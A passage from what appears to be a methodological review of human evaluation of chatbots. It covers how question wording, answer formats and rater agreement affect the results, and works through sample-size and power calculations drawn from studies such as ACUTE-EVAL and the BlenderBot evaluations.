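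Kern's team compared the layouts tweet by tweet, using the majority label under each one. Alpha between layouts was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement would have occurred even with identical screens, since three other people might well have given a different majority. The team also trained a language model on the labels from each layout, and the models' predictions about hate speech agreed much better than the labels had, with alphas of 0.75 to 0.84. This supports the explanation, because the models had apparently learned to identify hate speech in similar ways from all five sets of labels.

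The study didn't compare chatbots, so it doesn't show whether such changes would alter their ranking. But an effect of up to 7 percentage points on the average is larger than many differences between systems. A team that redesigned its rating screen between two versions of a chatbot could easily mistake that effect for progress.

### Changing the answer format for dialogue

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested four answer formats on chatbot replies. Three chatbots replied to each of 50 Reddit conversations, and 40 crowdworkers per format judged the replies for readability and coherence. In two of the formats, raters scored the replies relative to a human reply, whose score was fixed at 100 in one format and calculated automatically in the other.

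| Format | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence | Correlation between the two qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale, 1 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Score relative to a human reply set at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Score relative to a calculated value | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The Likert scale had the lowest agreement, partly because raters had different personal standards. Its agreement on readability rises from 0.59 to 0.75, the same as for ranking, when the measure ignores how harsh each rater is overall. A reference score probably helped in the other two formats by giving every rater the same starting point.

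But the reference may also have influenced people too much. Raters who scored replies relative to a human one gave very similar answers for readability and coherence, whereas the two ratings were almost unrelated among those using the Likert scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suggest that this may be anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on a number one has just seen. If everyone stays close to the same number, agreement rises even though the ratings contain less information about the replies. This could be a problem for a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot is readable but incoherent.

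The experiment measured agreement between raters and did not report how the three chatbots ranked under each format. It also found that people who had never rated chatbots agreed with each other more than experienced raters did. That result is doubtful because the inexperienced groups were larger in all four formats, with 33 people against 7 at the extreme. If the figures describe the reliability of a group's average rating, as such high values suggest, a larger group would get a higher figure even if its members agreed no more closely.

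### Changing only the words

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, isolated the wording better than most, although their raters judged routes on a map rather than conversations. People learned how a delivery vehicle gains and loses points, and then compared pairs of short routes. Three randomly assigned groups of nine people saw the same pairs. Only the question differed:

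- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

These questions can have different answers, because a vehicle may collect a coin while driving away from a much larger reward. Compared with the neutral first question, each of the others shifted people's choices in the direction the researchers intended, but the shifts were small and only the one for "immediate outcomes" was statistically significant.

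A follow-up experiment used a map with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it earned on the way. The question had no significant effect on this, but it unintentionally made people's choices fit good decision-making significantly better. Even when a new wording is chosen carefully, its effect is uncertain until it is tested.

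Rewording can also lower agreement even when raters see no difference in meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task had not changed. A second study found a drop of about 0.11. *Prompt Lottery* had ten professional annotators score answers under paraphrased instructions, and reports findings consistent with those of both studies. These drops are much smaller than the gap between the two specificity questions that Lowe and colleagues tried, which fits the suspicion that those questions measured different things.

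Larger changes to the instructions can affect both the average rating and how much annotators agree. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested an extra step intended to draw on annotators' lived experience. Harm ratings averaged 3.12 with the extra step and 2.78 without it, and answers to each item varied more when the step was included.

None of these experiments shows that a change of wording alone reversed the ranking of two chatbots. See and colleagues' two interestingness questions came close, but the answer format and the raters also changed. Li and colleagues compared several wordings for pairwise questions, but chose between them by how much raters agreed.

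A direct test would randomly assign raters to one of two wordings and have everyone judge the same chatbots, with the same examples and scale. It would need a lot of ratings. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 points under one wording and 0.1 under the other. With 100 independent ratings for each chatbot under each wording, and a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between those leads would be

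$$0.9 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{100}} = 0.18$$

The leads differ by 0.3 points, less than two standard errors, so even with 400 ratings it would be unclear whether the wording had made a difference.

### Can a language model test the wording instead?

Language models and people don't react to wording in the same way. A researcher could cheaply test thousands of differently worded questions on a model, but the results may not show which changes matter to human raters.

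Models can be sensitive to changes in wording that don't affect the meaning. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded the instructions for a model labelling text. A version with rearranged clauses gave results that differed from the other versions' by 8 to 28 percentage points. Replacing words with synonyms made a difference of only 3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

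Language models can also react too little when a rewording does change the meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared ratings of scenarios before and after rewording that changed their meaning. Human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, while GPT-4's moved by 0.42. The study reworded the scenarios rather than the rating question, and newer models may do better. Still, a team that tested its questions only on a model could reject a harmless rewording and miss one that people would understand quite differently.

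## How is a wording chosen by agreement, and is agreement enough?

Researchers can't reliably predict how people will react to a question, so they need to test different wordings on raters. Before comparing any chatbots, Li and colleagues wrote 13 questions about four qualities, measured how much raters agreed on the answer to each one, and kept the question with the highest agreement for each quality. Other teams have adopted these questions. For example, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reuses the exact phrasing because it was selected this way.

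The trial was too small to show that the winning questions were better than the others. Even a larger trial of the same kind would not show how raters interpreted the questions.

### Thirteen questions, two pairs of conversations

Li's team developed the questions for ACUTE-EVAL, a method in which a reader sees two whole conversations side by side and chooses between the highlighted speakers. The team knew that Lowe and colleagues had raised agreement by rewording a question, but found no systematic experiments on wording.

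The conversations came from two chat tasks, PersonaChat and Wizard of Wikipedia. In PersonaChat, speakers have invented biographies. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one speaker can look up facts in Wikipedia while discussing a topic with a curious partner.

For each task, the team handpicked one pair of conversations, one between two people and the other between a person and a weak chatbot that repeated itself a lot. It chose pairs in which raters should prefer the human speaker. It then collected about 20 judgements for each question, using the Wizard of Wikipedia pair for the three questions about knowledge and the PersonaChat pair for the other ten.

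Agreement is the percentage of judgements that went to the more popular answer, so if 17 out of 20 raters choose the same speaker, agreement is 85%. The questions the team kept are in bold.

| Quality | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" | 82.5% |
| Engagingness | **"Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"** | 87.5% |
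| Engagingness | "Which speaker do you think is more captivating?" | 84.2% |
| Interestingness | **"If you had to say one of these speakers is interesting"**, then **"and one is boring, who would you say is more interesting?"** | 86.7% |
| Interestingness | "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" | 81.5% |
| Interestingness | "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" | 69.6% |
| Interestingness | "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" | 70.8% |
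| Humanness | **"Which speaker sounds more human?"** | 76.9% |
| Humanness | "If you had to guess that one speaker is human", then "and one is a bot, which do you think is human?" | 71.4% |
| Humanness | "Which speaker sounds more like a real person?" | 76.9% |
| Knowledge | "Which speaker is more knowledgeable?" | 88.9% |
| Knowledge | **"If you had to say that one speaker is more knowledgeable"**, then **"and one is more ignorant, who is more knowledgeable?"** | 100% |
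| Knowledge | "Which speaker is more well-informed?" | 85.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that phrasing matters, pointing to the gap between 86.7% and 69.6% for interestingness.

These percentages look higher than the agreement figures in most other studies partly because of how the team calculated them. The more popular answer always gets at least half the judgements, and would average about 59% if 20 raters tossed coins. When 85% of raters choose one speaker, two randomly chosen raters give the same answer only about 75% of the time.

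Correcting for chance with alpha wouldn't help here. With only one pair of conversations, estimated chance agreement equals observed agreement, so alpha is 0 whether 60% or 95% of raters choose the human. If all raters choose the human, alpha is undefined.

The trial also varied the text of the answer buttons along with the questions. For "Who would you rather talk to for fun?", the button for the left-hand speaker read "Speaker 1 is more fun". A rater might find one speaker more fun but still prefer to talk to the other, and we can't tell whether such a rater followed the question or the button.

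### Could the differences be luck?

Li and colleagues used a binomial test to check whether raters favoured one speaker more often than they would by guessing. 15 of 20 judgements for the same speaker are enough for statistical significance. But the test doesn't compare wordings, which is what matters when choosing between them.

The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its percentages are enough for a rough one. The calculations below are not from the paper and assume 20 independent judgements per question. The actual number of judgements varied somewhat, since 76.9% isn't a possible result with 20.

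The best and worst interestingness questions scored roughly 17 out of 20 and 14 out of 20. If both wordings were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur almost half the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.45).

That comparison is generous to the trial, because it picks out the two most different questions from a set of four. A better check is to ask how far apart four equally good questions would usually be. The four interestingness questions averaged 77% agreement. If that were the true figure for all of them, the standard deviation of each result would be

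$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{20}} \approx 0.094$$

or 9.4 percentage points. The highest and lowest of four such results are 2.06 standard deviations apart on average, which is about 19 points. The actual gap was 17. The same calculation for the other qualities gives:

| Quality | Number of questions | Actual gap between highest and lowest | Average gap if all were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
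| Engagingness | 3 | 5 points | 14 points |
| Interestingness | 4 | 17 points | 19 points |
| Humanness | 3 | 6 points | 16 points |
| Knowledge | 3 | 15 points | 11 points |

Only the knowledge questions differed by more than chance would produce on average. Even for those, comparing 20 out of 20 with 17 out of 20 gives p = 0.23. So the trial doesn't establish which wording is best for any of the four qualities.

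It doesn't show that the wordings are equally good either. If two questions had true agreement rates of 85% and 70%, the better one would score higher about 83% of the time in a trial with 20 judgements of each. If the true rates were 80% and 75%, it would score higher only about 57% of the time. A trial of this size can help a team avoid a very poor wording, but it can't reliably rank several reasonable ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 70%, a team would need about 120 judgements of each question.

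Three wordings in the table begin "If you had to" and name both extremes, such as interesting and boring. This format had the highest agreement for interestingness and knowledge but the lowest for humanness. With so few judgements, neither result is a good reason to use the format or avoid it.

### What a high percentage can hide

More judgements would make the percentages more precise, but they would still describe only one pair of conversations. Agreement on a single pair depends on how clear the question is and how obviously the speakers differ. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) states that high agreement generally means the task is well defined and raters consistently notice the differences.

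A simple model shows why one pair can't separate the two. Suppose a share $c$ of raters understands the question, and a share $d$ of those raters chooses the human. Everyone else guesses. The share choosing the human is then

$$A = c \times d + \frac{1-c}{2}$$

A confusing question that measures the wrong quality can get as much agreement as a clear question that measures the right one. If everyone understands a question about interestingness and 85% find the human more interesting, agreement is 85%. If 30% of raters don't understand another question and guess, about half of them, or 15% of all raters, will choose the human. If the other 70% think the question is about repetition, and all choose the human because the chatbot obviously repeats itself, agreement is 70% + 15%, which is also 85%.

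Repetition is a concern here because both of the weak chatbots were very repetitive, and Li and colleagues note that crowdworkers strongly dislike this. If someone had suggested "Which speaker repeats themselves less?" as a question about engagingness, it might well have had the highest agreement of all. No researcher would accept that question as a measure of engagingness, but a less obvious case could go unnoticed, where a question wins because it makes raters think about repetition or any other quality on which the two speakers differ more plainly than in engagingness.

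The alternative questions for each quality also differ in meaning. A captivating speaker could be exhausting over a long conversation. "Which speaker sounds more human?" is about style, whereas the question that mentions a bot asks raters to identify the human. If the wording is chosen by agreement, the quality the study measures depends on which question raters answer most consistently.

Low agreement is just as ambiguous. The question about which speaker is more boring may have scored 69.6% because some raters missed the reversal and chose the speaker they found more interesting. If 85% of raters found the chatbot more boring and one in five misread the question this way, the chatbot would get 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of the answers. The low figure could also be due to chance or to a real difference in meaning, since some people may find a repetitive chatbot odd rather than boring.

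Li and colleagues accept that high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters read a question as intended, although they think it makes raters more likely to interpret it the same way. They leave it to the researcher to word the question so that it measures the intended quality. That is reasonable advice, but the researcher can't tell from the trial whether the wording succeeded.

Agreement also can't decide between wordings that tie, as "sounds more human" and "sounds more like a real person" did. A team could choose between them by finding out what they mean to raters. Some raters might take "human" to mean warm or fallible, and some might take "a real person" to mean someone who isn't putting on an act. The second reading could matter in PersonaChat, where everyone is playing a character.

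### How the winning questions performed

Before using the winning questions about engagingness, interestingness and humanness, the team tested each one on a comparison in which both highlighted speakers were the same chatbot. All three results were close to 50-50. This suggests that raters didn't favour the speaker on one side of the screen, which could have inflated agreement. The check doesn't show what the questions measure, because a chatbot should roughly tie with itself on any quality.

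In its main experiments, the team compared seven chatbots and humans on PersonaChat, and four chatbots and humans on Wizard of Wikipedia. It showed each pair of conversations to at most one rater. This gave more varied material, which the team found made results more repeatable. But it also means nobody measured how well raters agreed on the winning questions in ordinary use, where speakers often differed much less than in the trial.

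The team also tested raters by having them first compare a human with a weak chatbot. It excluded anyone who didn't choose the human from the results. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it would also exclude a careful rater who understood the question in a way that favoured the chatbot. Excluding such raters could hide misunderstandings that a wording test should find.

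The results mostly agreed with Likert ratings from earlier papers. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the engagingness question showed significant differences for eight of the ten pairs of speakers, while the Likert ratings showed them for six. On PersonaChat, Likert ratings of engagingness were available for nine pairs and differed significantly for five. The engagingness question showed significant differences for only three of those nine when readers judged conversations between chatbots and people, but for all nine when they judged conversations each chatbot had with itself.

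These comparisons don't show how much the choice of wording contributed, because the rating format also changed. Participants gave the earlier ratings on a scale, while readers gave the new ones by choosing between two speakers. A question rejected for lower agreement might have done just as well in the new format.

The choice of conversations can change which chatbot wins, even when the question's wording stays the same. When chatbots talked to people, readers preferred Hugging Face's chatbot to the ConvAI2 competition's baseline chatbot 55% of the time. In self-chats, where each chatbot talked to itself, they preferred it only 26% of the time, because its conversations quickly broke down. The choice of conversations could also affect which wording wins, and the trial used only one pair of conversations for each task.

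### Did the questions measure different qualities?

The main experiments provide some evidence about validity. If a question about knowledge measures knowledge, giving a chatbot access to Wikipedia should affect answers to that question more than answers to one about engagingness. The team tested chatbots that write their own replies and chatbots that select existing ones, each with and without access to Wikipedia.

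| Comparison | Won on engagingness | Won on knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Writes replies, with Wikipedia, against the same type without | 67% | 79% |
| Selects replies, with Wikipedia, against the same type without | 52% | 49% |
| Selects replies, with Wikipedia, against writes replies, with Wikipedia | 63% | 70% |
| Selects replies, without Wikipedia, against writes replies, with Wikipedia | 64% | 54% |

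The first and last rows are encouraging. In the first, access to Wikipedia helped more on the knowledge question. In the last, the chatbot without access was clearly more engaging but had only a small lead on knowledge. The second row is less encouraging, because Wikipedia made no difference to how knowledgeable the other type of chatbot seemed. Perhaps the replies it selected already sounded well informed. The question may therefore measure how knowledgeable a speaker sounds rather than how much accurate information it gives.

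The evidence is weaker for interestingness and humanness. The next table shows how often each of four speakers beat the chatbot that See and colleagues modified only to reduce repetition.

| Speaker | Engagingness | Interestingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation, the ConvAI2 winner | 68% | 52% | 53% |
| See and colleagues' more specific chatbot | 66% | 71% | 64% |
| Polyencoder, which selects existing replies | 69% | 75% | 68% |
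| Humans | 67% | 76% | 73% |

Readers clearly preferred Lost in Conversation for a long conversation, but they barely favoured it on the other two questions, so the engagingness question seems to measure something the others don't. The interestingness and humanness questions gave similar results. In all ten comparisons between these five speakers, the two questions had the same winner, and their results differed by at most 10 percentage points.

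That could mean that both questions captured one general impression, or that the more interesting speakers really did sound more human. Testing a chatbot designed to be interesting but obviously artificial would help to separate these explanations. The pair used in the wording trial couldn't do this, because the human was supposed to be better in every respect.

### Should raters agree?

Choosing questions by agreement means treating disagreement as a fault. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) warn that trying too hard to reduce disagreement could lead researchers to reward text that is less like natural human language. People vary in how they speak and what they like, so a question that everyone answers the same way may cover only the most predictable features of a text.

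For chatbots, choosing questions by agreement would favour those about obvious faults. Most people can agree that a reply is repetitive, but they have different senses of humour. If a team wrote a question about each and kept the one with higher agreement, it would stop measuring humour, even if users cared more about humour than repetition.

In a later paper, *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) argue for using correlation to assess the reliability of ratings. Suppose one rater gives three conversations 1, 2 and 3 points, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. They never agree on a score, but their ratings are perfectly correlated because the second rater always scores two points higher. Judged by agreement, the question would look useless, although both raters rank the conversations in the same order.

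This argument applies best to rating scales. But a team using pairwise comparisons could split its raters into two groups and check whether speakers that do well with one group also do well with the other. This check needs many conversations, so it wasn't possible with the single pairs in the wording trial.

Researchers can also repeat the whole evaluation with new raters and check whether the systems get similar scores. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* reports a correlation of 0.969 between the original and repeated results. For comparing chatbots, this kind of result is more directly useful than agreement because it concerns the scores used to rank them. But repeatable scores, like high agreement, don't prove that a question is valid.

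### A fuller test of a question

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 13-question trial with more raters and a wider range of conversations. A team that wanted to choose a wording more carefully could begin with cognitive interviews, which survey researchers use to find out how people understand a question. In these interviews, people answer the question while thinking aloud, then explain it in their own words. For "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", one person might imagine a long train journey with an entertaining stranger, and another might think about who would listen to their problems. If several people said they made their choice because the other speaker kept repeating itself, the team would know that the question was at least partly about repetition.

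A few interviews can reveal a misunderstanding but can't show how common it is. The short written reasons that Li and colleagues encourage raters to give could help show this if a team sorted the reasons for each wording by the quality they mention, such as humour, knowledge or repetition. People don't always know why they preferred a speaker, so their reasons are better evidence of how they understood the question than of what influenced their choice.

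The next step would be to try the surviving wordings on perhaps a dozen pairs of conversations. The team should randomly assign each rater to one wording and show everyone the same conversations and answer buttons. The set should include both easy and close pairs. The most informative pairs would set two qualities against each other, such as a witty speaker who repeats a joke against a dull speaker who never repeats anything. If raters asked about interestingness mostly chose the dull speaker, the team should suspect that they were judging repetition instead.

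Ten judgements per pair would give 120 for each wording, or 480 for four wordings. That is more than the original trial's roughly 260 judgements for all 13 questions, but it is manageable for a question that a team intends to use for years.

In *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Sedoc and Ungar (2020) asked people which of two systems responded better to a prompt, then used item response theory to assess both the chatbots and the prompts. The theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of the test takers and the quality of the questions at the same time. For example, a question that everyone gets right doesn't help distinguish stronger test takers from weaker ones. When choosing conversations for comparing wordings, the same approach could identify pairs that are too easy to show a difference between the wordings.

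The winning question then needs a retest with new raters and new conversations, because its trial score is probably too high. If four interestingness questions all had a true agreement of 77%, the best of them would average about 87% in a trial with 20 judgements each. The winner scored 86.7%, almost exactly what luck alone would produce. The retest should include the runner-up, since a lower score for the winner could just mean that the new conversations were harder to judge.

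Some raters should also answer the same question about the same conversations twice, with enough time in between to forget their first answers. If raters often contradict themselves, the question may be unclear or the speakers too similar. If they give the same answer both times but disagree with each other, they probably have different tastes or understand the question differently. Interviews could help show which explanation is right.

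Finally, the team should compare the answers with other measures. Answers to a good interestingness question should be closely related to other evidence of interest, such as how much of an optional longer transcript people read, and less closely related to measures of other qualities, such as the number of spelling mistakes or how often a speaker repeats a phrase. To avoid a halo effect, different people should answer the questions being compared.

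These checks can give conflicting results. A wording with slightly lower agreement is usually the better choice if it matches other measures of interestingness more closely. Extra raters can reduce the effect of random disagreement, but they can't correct a question that measures the wrong thing.

### Recording the wording

Once a team has chosen a wording, it can record it on the form that Shimorina and Belz published in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*. The form has fields for the exact question raters see, and the name and definition they are given for the quality. It also covers the possible answers, the statistical power of the sample (its chance of detecting a real difference), and how the researchers selected the material, so a team using one handpicked pair of conversations would have to report that.

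*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) added a question for recording the standard name of each quality, so that readers can find studies that measured the same quality under different names. To choose the standard name, researchers should give most weight to the question raters answered, then, in order, to what raters saw on the screen, the definition, the training, and the name used in the study. A study of "engagingness" whose raters judged who repeated themselves less would therefore be listed under repetition. The new version also has separate entries for agreement between raters and for each rater's consistency when asked again.

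The datasheet classifies specificity as a feature that can make text better in one situation and worse in another. So even if raters agree closely on a specificity question, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better chatbot.

*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that researchers can complete most of the form before collecting any ratings. Belz and Thomson recommend doing so as part of preregistration, in which a team records its plans in advance. Without preregistration, a team could try several questions on its own chatbot and report only the one that gives the best result. The team can still run pilot studies, but it should settle on the question before comparing the systems it wants to rank.

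The datasheet's section on quality criteria covers the final question but not the alternatives, so researchers need to report rejected wordings separately. Li and colleagues published all 13 of their wordings with the agreement figures, so readers can see how little agreement differed between the chosen wordings and the rest.

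## Which questions tell two systems apart, and how many ratings do they need?

A valid question is of little use if it takes ten thousand ratings to show a difference between two systems. The number needed depends on the question, the answer format and the systems being compared. For example, asking which reply is more interesting may separate a chatty system from a terse one with few ratings, but fail to separate two equally chatty systems.

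### Working out the number of ratings

Researchers often plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size and a 5% chance of finding a difference when the systems don't differ.

For a pairwise comparison without ties, let $p$ be the share of judgements that the better system would win in the long run. The number of judgements needed is

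$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power.

| True win rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 194 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 80% | about 20 |

Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the work.

For a Likert item, the number depends on the gap $d$ between the two averages and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ratings. With a gap of 0.10 points and a standard deviation of 0.86, each system needs

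$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.86^2}{0.10^2} \approx 1{,}160$$

or roughly 1,200 ratings. These are the gap and the typical spread that See and colleagues found for interestingness when they compared their more specific chatbot with the version that had only repetition control. With about 100 people per version, they had only a 13% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. In the pairwise test, where the specific version won 84.1% of the time, about 15 judgements would have been enough, although the raters and the referent had changed along with the format.

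Both formulas assume independent ratings, but ratings of the same conversation tend to be alike. If a study collects ten ratings per conversation, and ratings within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many ratings as the formulas give, so the 194 judgements become about 370.

Ties complicate the comparison between formats. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues calculated sample sizes before testing four small chatbots. In one format, participants had to choose the better of two responses at each turn. In the other, they marked every response they found appropriate, which could be both or neither. The calculations gave 196 turns for the forced choice and 667 for the format with ties, so the forced choice seemed to need only 30% as many.

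That saving is misleading because the two figures are for different gaps between the chatbots. The 196 is for a 60–40 split, a gap of 20 points, while the 667 is for a gap of 10 points. A forced choice would need about 780 turns to detect a 10-point gap, which is a 55–45 split.

The forced choice found a significant difference between two chatbots (62% to 38%) that the other format missed. Liu and colleagues warn that forcing a choice can exaggerate small differences. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the 198 turns came from only 21 conversations.

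Participants also judged one chatbot at a time. All four chatbots scored between 83% and 94% for appropriateness, and the smallest model, which had lost to a larger one in the pairwise tests, came first. Participants who approved everything may have caused this. They are harder to spot than participants who always pick the first response in a pairwise test, because someone who approves every response from a single chatbot may simply like them all.

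### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

Smith and colleagues tested the format, the question and the pair of systems together. They used five methods:

- Participants chose between two chatbots' responses at every turn.
- Readers chose between two whole conversations that people had held with the chatbots.
- Readers chose between two self-chats, in which each chatbot talked to itself.
- Participants talked to one chatbot and marked whether each response was engaging, human-like or interesting.
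- The same participants rated that chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end.

For the pairwise methods, Smith's team used the engagingness, humanness and interestingness questions that Li and colleagues had chosen for agreement between raters, and reworded them slightly for choices between single responses. "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" became "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?", and the other two questions also asked about responses instead of speakers. Smith's team calls the first question "preference" in the paper but "engaging" in the released code.

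They compared the standard 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, an open chatbot from Facebook, with three alternatives. The first was the same model without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The second was a BlenderBot with 90 million parameters. The third also had 2.7 billion parameters but had learned only from Reddit discussions, without further training on conversations. The table shows how often the standard version won.

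| Alternative | Question | Pairwise, each turn | Pairwise, conversations with people | Pairwise, self-chats | One chatbot, each turn | One chatbot, final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | Preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Shorter replies | Humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Shorter replies | Interestingness | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Smaller model | Preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
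| Smaller model | Humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| Smaller model | Interestingness | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| No conversation training | Preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| No conversation training | Humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| No conversation training | Interestingness | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

No method or question was best throughout. Pairwise methods were much better at detecting differences in reply length, probably because raters saw long and short replies side by side. Choosing at every turn worked best when one model had no conversation training. Smith and colleagues suggest that this model's nonsensical replies were more obvious to someone chatting with it than to someone reading the chat. The final ratings gave the largest margins against the smaller model.

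The best question also varied with the evaluation method. In the reply-length comparison, interestingness gave the widest margin when the chatbots talked to people, but the narrowest in self-chats. Humanness barely separated BlenderBot from the model without conversation training when readers compared whole conversations (a 54% win rate), but the win rate was 93% when participants chose at every turn.

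The per-turn columns look more decisive than the individual judgements were, because they count a whole conversation as a win if BlenderBot did better than the other model on more of its turns. Against the model without conversation training, BlenderBot won 82% of the individual turns on preference but 93% of the conversations. The researchers also left out the opening turns, partly because this increased BlenderBot's lead. They assumed BlenderBot was the better chatbot and treated a higher win rate as greater sensitivity, so a method biased towards BlenderBot would have looked more sensitive.

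A small difference in behavior can affect the result. The standard BlenderBot won only 26% to 31% of first turns against the smaller model, apparently because it was less likely to answer "Hi!" with a greeting.

Rating each pair on each question took an average of 5.73 hours of rater time when participants chose at every turn, and 6.03 hours when readers compared conversations, or about 40 and 54 judgements an hour respectively. Combining these speeds with the formula above gives a rough estimate of the time needed for 80% power, if the true win rates equal the observed ones. The per-turn figures use individual turns after the first.

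| Alternative and question | Choosing at each turn | Choosing between conversations with people |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies, interestingness | 70% win rate, 70 minutes | 85% win rate, 16 minutes |
| Smaller model, humanness | 56% win rate, 13.5 hours | 61% win rate, 3 hours |
| No conversation training, preference | 82% win rate, 25 minutes | 70% win rate, 52 minutes |

These estimates leave out training the raters, and comparing conversations may cost more than they suggest because someone first has to hold the conversations.

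Rating one chatbot at a time took 4.39 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions at once. Rating all four chatbots therefore took about 18 hours, while asking three questions about three pairs took 52 to 54 hours with either pairwise method. For a team with many systems and questions, this saving could outweigh the lower sensitivity to reply length. But final ratings were less stable. When the researchers divided the data into 45-minute blocks of rater time, win rates based on final ratings had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 percentage points, compared with 6 to 9 for self-chats. Fewer final ratings in each block explain much of this difference.

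Smith and colleagues also tried combining per-turn choices with self-chat comparisons. The combination performed reasonably well on all three pairs, but it didn't beat the best single method on any of them. Three pairs are too few to establish which method suits which kind of difference.

### When engagingness and humanness give different margins

BlenderBot's developers had already used Li and colleagues' engagingness and humanness questions in 2020 to compare their chatbot with Google's Meena. Readers saw one conversation with each chatbot and answered one of the two questions.

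| BlenderBot version | Beat Meena on engagingness | Beat Meena on humanness |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 75% | 65% |
| Same, trained to avoid overused phrases | 64% | 70% |
| Same as the first, without a minimum reply length | 50% | 46% |
| 9.4 billion parameters | 67% | 66% |
| 90 million parameters | 61% | 59% |

A team would pick the first version if it chose by engagingness, but the second if it chose by humanness. The second version's five-point lead on humanness is weak evidence, because confirming a difference that small in win rate against Meena would take well over a thousand judgements of each version. Reply length had a much clearer effect. Requiring longer replies raised the win rate by 25 points on engagingness and 19 on humanness, so the answers to both questions depended on length.

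The developers also compared the smallest version with the 2.7-billion-parameter version in self-chats. The larger one won 57% of the engagingness judgements, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. They typically used about 140 judgements for such tests, but detecting a true 57% win rate takes about 400, so the result is weak evidence that the two were equally engaging.

The same caution applies to a tie with humans. BlenderBot won 49% of engagingness comparisons against conversations between people, but its developers did not believe they were close to solving open-ended conversation. The chats were short, began with "Hi!" and rarely went beyond getting to know each other, so raters had little chance to notice that BlenderBot repeated the same phrases across conversations and forgot everything between them.

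The choice of human speakers also mattered. The 49% was against Google employees, who may have known each other. Against crowdworkers, BlenderBot won 56%, which wasn't a significant lead.

### Continuous scales and repeated results

Some of the loss of sensitivity on Likert items comes from differences between raters. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* describes a way to reduce this loss. Participants exchanged at least ten messages with a chatbot, then rated their agreement with seven statements on a slider from 0 to 100, labeled only at the ends, "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". From each rating, the researchers subtracted the average of all that person's ratings, then divided by the standard deviation of that person's ratings, so that harsh and lenient raters counted equally.

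Each participant talked to five ordinary chatbots and one that the researchers had deliberately broken so that it gave random replies with some words swapped for unrelated ones. The researchers kept a participant's ratings only if they were significantly lower for the broken chatbot. In two runs, 69.5% and 56.0% of participants passed. This check catches people who give everything high marks, and unlike a check against other raters' answers, it doesn't require people to agree with each other.

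The two runs tested the same ten chatbots with freely chosen topics, and the overall scores correlated at 0.969. The table shows the gap in standard deviations between the best and worst chatbots in the first run, and the correlation between the runs.

| Statement | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot stays on topic." | 1.45 | 0.951 |
| "I felt that the chatbot kept being repetitive during the conversation." | 1.35 | 0.936 |
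| "The chatbot was consistent throughout the conversation." | 0.91 | 0.899 |
| "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting." | 0.87 | 0.952 |
| "The conversation with the chatbot was fun/enjoyable." | 0.84 | 0.927 |
| "It was obvious that I was talking to a chatbot" (opening words) | 0.71 | 0.646 |
| "The chatbot's English was fluent and natural throughout the conversation." | 0.56 | 0.960 |

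The chatbots' scores differed most on staying on topic and repetition, and these two questions ranked them differently. For example, the least repetitive chatbot in the first run was below average at staying on topic. Fluency scores differed least but were still repeatable, because they consistently divided the ten chatbots into a stronger and a weaker group.

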